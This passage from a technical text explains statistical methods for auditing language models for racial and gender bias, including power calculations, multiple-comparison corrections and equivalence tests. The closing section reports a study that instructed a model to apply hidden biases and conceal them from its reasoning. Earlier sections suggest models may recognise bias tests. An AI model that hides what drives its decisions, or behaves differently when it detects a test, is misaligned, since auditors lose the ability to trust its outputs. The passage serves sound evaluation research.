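The evidence of gender bias in DeepSeek comes from the direction of its rating changes. With gender in the description, it rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.90 to 2.44. Without the demographic details, the flip rate hardly changed but the ratio fell to 1.00. Changing one detail at a time showed the same pattern. Changing only the gender gave a flip rate of 11.0 percent and a ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name, to another of the same gender and race, gave a flip rate of 9.9 percent and a ratio of 1.02.

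The corresponding test in Gemini is flawed because the ratings with only the gender or only the name changed came from the second online service, while the ratings they were compared with came from the first. Changing only the gender altered 19.2 percent of Gemini's ratings and changing only the name altered 18.5 percent, yet changing both altered just 11.7 percent. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender make the model more stable, but the switch of service may account for many of the extra changes.

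Hospital staff had given level 1, which means the patient needs resuscitation, to 16.8 percent of the patients in the sample, but Gemini gave it to only 1.6 percent. When the prompt told Gemini to reason step by step, it put 93 percent of patients at level 1. The changes then went against women and men equally often, and the gap at the cut-off almost vanished. Gemini had not become fairer in any useful sense, because it now gave nearly every patient the same rating.

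### FairFund-Bench

Lukk used a five-point scale to test whether models favour some people's requests for aid. FairFund-Bench contains 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, built from 15 scenarios. Each scenario has five explanations of how the need arose, and each explanation appears under names associated with four races and two genders. Fourteen models, run at temperature 0, rated the funding priority of one appeal at a time.

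The models rated appeals under Black names 0.09 points higher than appeals under White names (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14). The difference was 0.06 for Hispanic names (0.02 to 0.11) and 0.05 for Asian names (0.005 to 0.09). Gender had no clear effect. Every appeal carried a name, so these figures are differences between groups, and all three use the same White ratings for comparison.

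A gap of 0.09 is a net difference of nine one-point steps per 100 ratings. Suppose the cut-off is 4 and 30 percent of White appeals pass. Black appeals would pass up to 39 percent of the time if all nine steps crossed the cut-off, or about 33 percent if the shift were spread over the scale as in the ordinal model. A 39 percent pass rate would breach the four-fifths guideline, while 33 percent would not. Lukk has published the models' responses, so anyone can check which figure is closer to the actual rate.

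The explanation of an applicant's need affected ratings more than the applicant's name did. In one rent scenario, the applicant lost a job after missing shifts because of drinking. Another version adds that the applicant has started treatment and is more than 30 days sober. Across the scenarios, adding a sign of recovery like this raised ratings by 0.21 to 0.31 points, about three times the gap between Black and White names.

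The contrast was larger when the models divided $10,000 among several applicants. Applicants who showed a sign of recovery received $795 more on average, and people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had caused it themselves. The average racial gap, regardless of which group received more, was $36 when the appeals differed only in the applicants' names and $121 when each name came with a different scenario. Lukk's statement that explanations outweighed demographics by roughly an order of magnitude refers to the $36 gap, not to the ratings.

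The $36 is so low because most models gave everyone the same amount when only the names differed. The median model did so in all of these prompts, but in only 2 percent of those with different scenarios. Models may recognize the first kind of prompt as a bias test, or they may treat identical cases alike. Part of the increase to $121 may also be noise, because these are averages of absolute gaps, and chance differences can add to them only when a model gives unequal amounts.

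When the models ranked the appeals instead of rating them, some of the differences changed direction. Asian applicants came 0.067 places behind White applicants (0.017 to 0.116), although they had been ahead on ratings. Hispanic applicants came 0.044 places behind, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black applicants were level with White ones. A ranking forces the model to put someone first even if it finds no difference. Chen and Xiao's models similarly had to choose between résumés until they were allowed to declare a tie. Some models gave tied ranks anyway, which Lukk excluded as invalid. Including them left the Asian gap almost unchanged, at 0.065.

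The reversal depends on two small estimates, an Asian advantage on ratings and an Asian disadvantage on rankings. Judging by their confidence intervals, neither would be significant after correction for the eight race and gender comparisons on the two tasks. Lukk's statistical model lets the 14 language models differ in how high their scores are overall but not in how they respond to race, so the intervals may be too narrow to support claims about other language models. Young and Matthews note in their pain audit that the choice between rating and ranking mattered about as much as the demographic cues in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of hiring, lending and medical triage.

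FairFund-Bench also gives each model a single bias score, the average absolute value of its standardized race and gender differences across the tasks. Lukk standardizes the differences by dividing them by the median of the 14 models' standard deviations, so noisier ratings don't lower a model's score and using little of the scale doesn't inflate it. The scores run from 0.03 to 0.08, well below the threshold for a small effect.

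Seven models share the lowest score of 0.03, which may be no more than noise. The rating task has 150 appeals per race. If a model's ratings of the same appeal under two names have a correlation of 0.9, the standardized difference between two races has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.9)}{150}} \approx 0.037.$$

A model whose ratings varied only randomly with the name, without favouring any race, would then have an average absolute difference of about 0.03 on this task.

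## Sample sizes, planted differences and equivalence tests

An auditor can calculate in advance how small a difference a study is likely to detect. This requires an estimate of how much a cue's effect varies between items, which a pilot can supply. If the study finds no difference, a similar calculation gives the size of the difference it could have missed.

### The number of items

Suppose a cue changes the average rating by Δ, and the changes in individual items' ratings have a standard deviation of $s$. Over $n$ items, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$. A score is significant at the 5 percent threshold if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would miss it, because half of all estimates fall below the true value. For 80 percent power, Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80 percent of normally distributed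 estimates lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below their average. Setting Δ to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for two models answering the same questions, but it works equally well for one model rating the same items under two prompts.

| Difference sought | Items needed, s = 0.5 | Items needed, s = 0.3 |
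|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 785 | 283 |
| 0.10 points | 196 | 71 |
| 0.20 points | 49 | 18 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many items. An auditor whose set of items is fixed can instead solve the formula for Δ to get the minimum detectable effect, $2.80\,s/\sqrt{n}$.

If ratings are whole numbers and rarely move by more than one step, $s$ is close to the square root of the flip rate, so an $s$ of 0.5 corresponds to a flip rate of about 25 percent and an $s$ of 0.3 to about 9 percent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the same approximation for right and wrong answers. At the flip rates in the EQUITRIAGE audit, detecting a gap of 0.05 levels would take about 380 patients with DeepSeek but nearly 1,400 with Nemotron.

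These numbers assume that the model rates every item under both prompts. If each group has its own items, the differences between items no longer cancel out, and the number of ratings needed per group is $2 \times 2.80^2 \times \text{SD}^2/\Delta^2$, where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings themselves. With the SD of 1.32 from Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit, detecting a gap of 0.05 points would take about 10,900 ratings per group instead of 785.

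Many power calculators assume unpaired data, and it is easy to make mistakes when adapting their results to paired data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two models answer 65 and 60 percent of the same questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.30 between their scores. The comparison needs 1,028 questions. Three of five common tools and formulas give an answer that covers the variance of only one model, so a user who multiplies it by one minus the correlation gets 515.

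Kotawala also points out that a study with a p-value just under 0.05 has about half the items needed for 80 percent power, since $(1.96/2.80)^2$ is 0.49. Even if its estimate were exactly right, a repeat with the same number of items would reach significance only about half the time.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student essays written with a model's help, had low power, with about 20 essays per gender in each condition. With an ordinary, neutral model, it found a non-significant difference of 0.22 standard deviations, well below the minimum detectable effect of 0.875. The study attributes the null result to low power rather than an absence of bias, but the data can't show that bias was present either. Detecting a difference of 0.22 would take about 325 essays per gender.

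### Estimating the spread from a pilot

The spread $s$ depends on the number of runs. For a deviation score with $K$ runs per item in each condition,

$$s^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{K},$$

where $\tau$ is the item-by-group variation and $\sigma$ the run noise, as before. A pilot with two runs per condition can estimate both. Half the average squared difference between two identical runs gives $\sigma^2$, and subtracting the run-noise term from the variance of the item-level differences gives $\tau^2$.

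Suppose the differences in a pilot with two runs have a variance of 0.36 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. Then $\tau^2$ is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. The table shows the sample sizes needed to detect a deviation of 0.10 points.

| Runs per item in each condition | s | Items | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 479 | 958 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 283 | 1,132 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 184 | 1,472 |

One run per item needs the fewest calls but the most items. If writing a new item costs $c$ and one call costs $a$, the cheapest design has about

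$$K = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c}{a}}$$

runs per condition. With the pilot's values, an item that costs as much as ten calls justifies five runs, and one that costs as much as 100 calls justifies 15. A single run is usually best when calls are the only cost, but *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives an exception for a measure in which part of the run noise falls with the square of the number of runs.

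Setting the temperature to 0 instead of averaging more runs can increase the variance between questions. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12, and run noise adds 1/6 to the variance of a single answer. At temperature 0, the run noise disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Averaging more runs can reduce the 1/6 at temperature 1 but not the 1/4 at temperature 0.

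Small pilots give only a rough estimate of $s$. If the estimate from a 30-item pilot is that an audit needs 196 items, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 124 to 354 items, assuming normally distributed differences. The pilot should also use the model that the auditor plans to test. Popov's pilot used a different model and overestimated the run noise. Variation between models is even harder to estimate. In Kishore's simulated example with three models, the estimated variance in their strictness was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

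Δ should be the smallest difference that would matter to the people affected, not the gap observed in the pilot. With 30 items and an $s$ of 0.5, the pilot's standard error is 0.09, so an observed gap of 0.10 could easily be noise.

### What counts as an item

The formula also assumes independent items, but many audits create hundreds of prompts from a few templates. Miller found that standard errors on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, were three times as large after accounting for the shared passages. An audit whose standard errors increased by the same factor would need nine times as many prompts as the formula suggests.

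With enough data points, almost any difference is statistically significant. One solution is to average over related prompts before testing. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which has about two billion data points, calculates one average bias score for each entity, such as a named politician or company, so the sample size is the number of entities rather than the number of calls.

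### Correcting for many groups

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but can detect more differences. In an audit of eight groups, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

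The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee, that on average no more than 5 percent of the reported differences will be false. For an audit of eight groups, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/8, the next with 0.05 × 2/8 and so on. It then treats the largest p-value that meets its threshold, and all smaller ones, as significant. The table shows five invented p-values from such an audit. The other three are above 0.05 and are not significant under any method.

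| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 0.022 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |

Without correction, all five would count as significant. Bonferroni accepts one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

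For eight comparisons, Bonferroni replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula with 2.73, which raises the number of items by a factor of about 1.6, from 196 to 320 in the earlier example. Dunnett's multiplier for eight groups and a shared baseline is 2.71, so it requires almost as many items. The number of items rises slowly with more comparisons, and 36 comparisons need about 2.1 times as many as one. A sensible approach is to plan with Bonferroni and analyse with Holm, which always finds at least as many significant differences as Bonferroni.

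### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

In FairFund-Bench, models favoured minority applicants when rating them but not when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 profiles in each domain and put each of 40 names on every profile, with five names for each combination of four races and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. Including side experiments, the audit used 40,726 requests.

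There is no unprompted baseline, so the 36 planned comparisons compare groups with each other. They cover three racial gaps and one gender gap in each domain and format, and none was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The table gives the rating gaps between Black and White names.

| Domain | Gap | 95 percent interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 | 0.064 |
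| Lending | +0.045 | +0.016 to +0.074 | 0.042 |
| Triage | +0.003 | −0.015 to +0.021 | 0.026 |

The lending gap is larger than its minimum detectable effect but still failed the corrected test, because the last column uses the uncorrected 5 percent threshold. The gap's interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.003. With 36 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0014 unless others are also very low. If the plan had corrected the 12 rating comparisons separately, the threshold would have been 0.0042 and the lending gap would have passed. Fixing the set of comparisons in advance prevented it from being chosen based on the results, but "none of 36" makes the evidence for a small advantage sound weaker than it is. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their ratings fit a small, consistent preference for Black names.

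For ranking, they first found a Black–White gap in hiring of +0.03 places (−0.15 to +0.20), an interval too wide to rule out the penalty in FairFund-Bench. After they added 12,000 ranked applications, the gap was +0.008 (−0.044 to +0.060). The new interval excludes a penalty as large as the published 0.067 places, but the published figure was for Asian applicants, not Black applicants. In lending and triage, the minimum detectable effects were 0.13 and 0.23 places, so they could easily have missed a penalty of the published size.

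The study may also help explain why FairFund-Bench's models split money equally when only the names differed. The five models gave four applications tied ranks whenever they differed only in the name, but also whenever they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models may therefore be responding to identical content rather than to race. The two explanations are hard to separate because, when asked what the request was for, the models described both kinds of prompt as a fairness test 89 percent of the time.

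The title, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, refers partly to the order of the applications. The application listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations in rank, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. But the interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the data don't establish that position matters more than demographics.

A more basic limitation is that there are only 12 profiles. The statistical model lets profiles differ in their average rating but not in how much a name affects that rating. If the true racial gap varied between hiring profiles with a standard deviation of 0.08 points, that variation alone would produce a standard error of $0.08/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.023, as large as the one reported. Removing any one profile changed the main estimates by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. This is reassuring but not a strict test, because a single profile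 could differ from the average by about 0.22 standard deviations without causing a larger change.

### A false gap from mismatched applications

Vohra and Ravikiran also tried two rewordings of the rating instruction on a subset of the hiring applications. Under one rewording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. This gap of −0.42 points, or −0.32 standard deviations, would have been by far the largest racial difference in the ratings, and it was in the opposite direction to the main result.

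It was an error in how the schedule matched names to applications. Suppose an auditor goes through 12 profiles and 40 names in rotation, starting each list again when it runs out. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by four, the first profile only receives names 1, 5, 9 and so on. A similar pattern had put Black names on weaker applications more often. With the original instruction, the applications that the subset paired with Black names averaged 2.96, and those paired with White names averaged 3.39.

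Once the researchers compared the old and new wording on the same applications, the wording changed the racial gap by −0.01 standard deviations (interval −0.07 to +0.06). They then repeated the test with equal numbers of each group's names on every application, and the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

Subtracting each application's unprompted baseline would also have removed the false gap. An auditor who only wants to measure gaps between groups can still use the baseline as a check, because the items shown with each group's cue should have the same average baseline rating.

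### Planted differences

A null result is more convincing if the same study can detect a known difference. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of four sizes in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted difference | Recovered | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to +0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to +0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | +0.14 to +0.25 |
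| 0.50 | 0.48 | +0.33 to +0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted differences, but only the two largest estimates are distinguishable from zero. This agrees with the minimum detectable effect of 0.23 places for triage rankings. The disputed penalty of 0.067 places lies between the two sizes that the test could not reliably detect.

The planted differences were in rankings, so they don't show what the rating analysis could detect. They also don't test whether the models recognize the names as Black or White. If a model didn't recognize them, the analysis could still recover every planted difference while the audit found no bias.

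As another check, the researchers ran FairFund-Bench's own appeals through their five models. The rating gap for Black names was +0.193 points, with an interval from −0.133 to +0.544. The direction matches the published result, but the interval is too wide to confirm it.

### Testing whether a gap is small enough

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes the usual equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference could lie above the upper margin, and the other whether it could lie below the lower margin. Rejecting both possibilities at the 5 percent level establishes equivalence. The auditor can instead check whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies within the margins. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error on one side.

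For the hiring ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran chose an equivalence margin of 0.090 points, the gap FairFund-Bench published for Black names. The gap in the hiring ratings was +0.047, with a standard error of 0.023. Its 90 percent interval, about 0.009 to 0.084, lies within the margin (equivalence test p = 0.029), and its 95 percent interval, 0.002 to 0.092, excludes zero. Before correction for multiple comparisons, the gap is therefore significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than 0.090.

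The result passed narrowly and would have failed if the standard error had been 0.027 instead of 0.023. The reported standard error leaves out some sources of error, including variation between runs, as Vohra and Ravikiran note. If the true gap also varied between profiles by 0.05 points, that alone would raise the standard error to about 0.027.

Equivalence tests need many items when the margin is narrow. If the true difference is zero and the margin is $m$, 80 percent power requires

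$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2\, s^2}{m^2}.$$

With an $s$ of 0.5 and a margin of 0.10, this gives 214 items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses 0.84 in place of 1.28. That gives only 60 percent power when the true difference is zero, because the test can fail at either the upper or the lower margin.

If the true difference isn't zero, the required sample size depends on the distance from that difference to the nearer margin. When the difference is large enough that only one side matters, the formula should use 0.84, with $m - |\Delta|$ in place of $m$. A true difference of 0.05 raises the requirement from 214 items to about 620, and one of 0.08 raises it to nearly 3,900. Showing equivalence is therefore very hard when a model has a small bias just inside the margin.

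### How to choose the margin

A margin taken from an earlier study is as uncertain as that study's estimate. Lukk's estimate of 0.09 has a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.14. If the true value was 0.05, the hiring gap of 0.047 is about the same size, even though it passed the test for being smaller. The two estimates differ by 0.043, with a standard error of about 0.033, so the difference is not significant. The test shows that the hiring gap is probably below 0.090, but it doesn't show that the gap is smaller than the true gap in requests for aid.

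Some researchers set the equivalence margin at half a standard deviation of the ratings. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two systems for adjusting sound on a five-point scale. This rule would have allowed a margin of 0.44 points, but the study used a stricter 0.25. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems passed as equivalent even though the interval excluded zero. For the hiring ratings, half a standard deviation would be 0.66 points, which is far too much for a bias audit because an employer could reject many more people from one group while staying within that margin.

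Medical researchers sometimes base the margin on what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where people start to say they feel "slightly better" after a change of about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, or 0.9 points out of 10. Young and Matthews's pain audit uses a one-point margin, which is close to this, and a much stricter quarter-point margin. But a difference too small for a patient to feel could still change a prescription if the rating is near a cut-off.

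When ratings lead to decisions, the auditor can derive the equivalence margin from the decision rule. For example, if 30 percent of one group pass, the four-fifths guideline requires a pass rate of at least 24 percent in the other group, which is 6 percentage points lower. If every changed rating moved by one point and crossed the cut-off, an average gap of 0.06 points would reach that limit, so 0.06 is a cautious margin and 0.09 would be too wide. With an $s$ of 0.5 and no true difference, a test using the 0.06 margin needs about 600 items.

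Testing the pass rate directly is better still. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models made yes-or-no decisions on the hiring applications, they shortlisted 56 percent, and the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points (−0.5 to +0.2). Even at the lower end of that interval, the ratio of pass rates would be about 0.99. For this decision, that result is much more reassuring than the narrow pass on ratings, although the profile limitation applies here too.

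*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes using existing regulatory tolerances as equivalence margins and making companies prove that their models stay within them. Under an ordinary significance test, a company with a small dataset is likely to pass because the test has low power, while one with a huge dataset may fail over a trivial gap. An equivalence test instead gives companies a reason to collect more data, because a company with too little can't show that its model is fair enough.

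*Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, says that feasibility often determines the smallest effect researchers can study reliably. This limit is a reason to report which effects a study could detect, but it doesn't make larger effects harmless.

Anyone who chooses a margin after seeing the results can make it wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore reports the narrowest margin that each result would have met and calls it an exclusion bound, not evidence of equivalence. The hiring audit's 0.084 can be read the same way. If the largest acceptable gap is 0.06, the ratings don't rule out a larger one.

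### Minimum detectable effects in an automated search for bias

An audit that searches for unknown biases needs a much larger correction. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest attributes that might affect decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Another model then wrote two versions of each application, for instance one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Seven models accepted or rejected each version, and the researchers looked for attributes that affected the decisions but that the models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning.

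They tested 30 to 190 attributes per model, with a Bonferroni correction. Their minimum detectable effects, in percentage points, assume that 20 percent of decisions differ between the two versions.

| Pairs of applications | 5 percent threshold | 0.1 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 800 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

The formula at the start of this section gives the same values when $s = \sqrt{0.20} \approx 0.447$. For 800 pairs at the 5 percent threshold, the result is $2.80 \times 0.447/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.044$. The stricter threshold replaces 2.80 with 4.13, which roughly doubles the number of pairs needed to detect the same effect.

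Arcuschin and colleagues reported 52 biases of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. All the gender differences favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic differences favoured minorities. Some of these effects are well below those in the table, partly because fewer than 20 percent of decisions differed in many comparisons. When decisions differ in 5 percent of 2,500 pairs, the minimum detectable effect at the 0.1 percent threshold falls to about 1.8 points.

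The researchers describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict threshold removes borderline findings. The threshold probably leads them to undercount biases, but it inflates the estimated sizes of those that pass. When power is low, an estimate is more likely to pass if chance has made it too large. Stopping a test early because the evidence looks strong, as they did for many attributes, inflates the estimates further.

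The published confidence intervals are probably too wide. A third of them include zero even though every bias passed a strict paired test. The method used to calculate them is designed for independent groups and ignores the pairing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 percentage points more often for ethnic minority applicants, with a published interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points. The p-value of the paired test implies an interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6 points.

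Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases in the model itself, which tests more of the audit than planting differences in its rankings. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants with certain attributes and not to mention this in its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, all in the right direction. It missed the other six because the check on the model's reasoning wrongly counted ordinary financial terms as mentions of the attribute. An explicit instruction can produce a much stronger bias than the few percentage points found in the unmodified models, so this detection rate may not apply to small biases.
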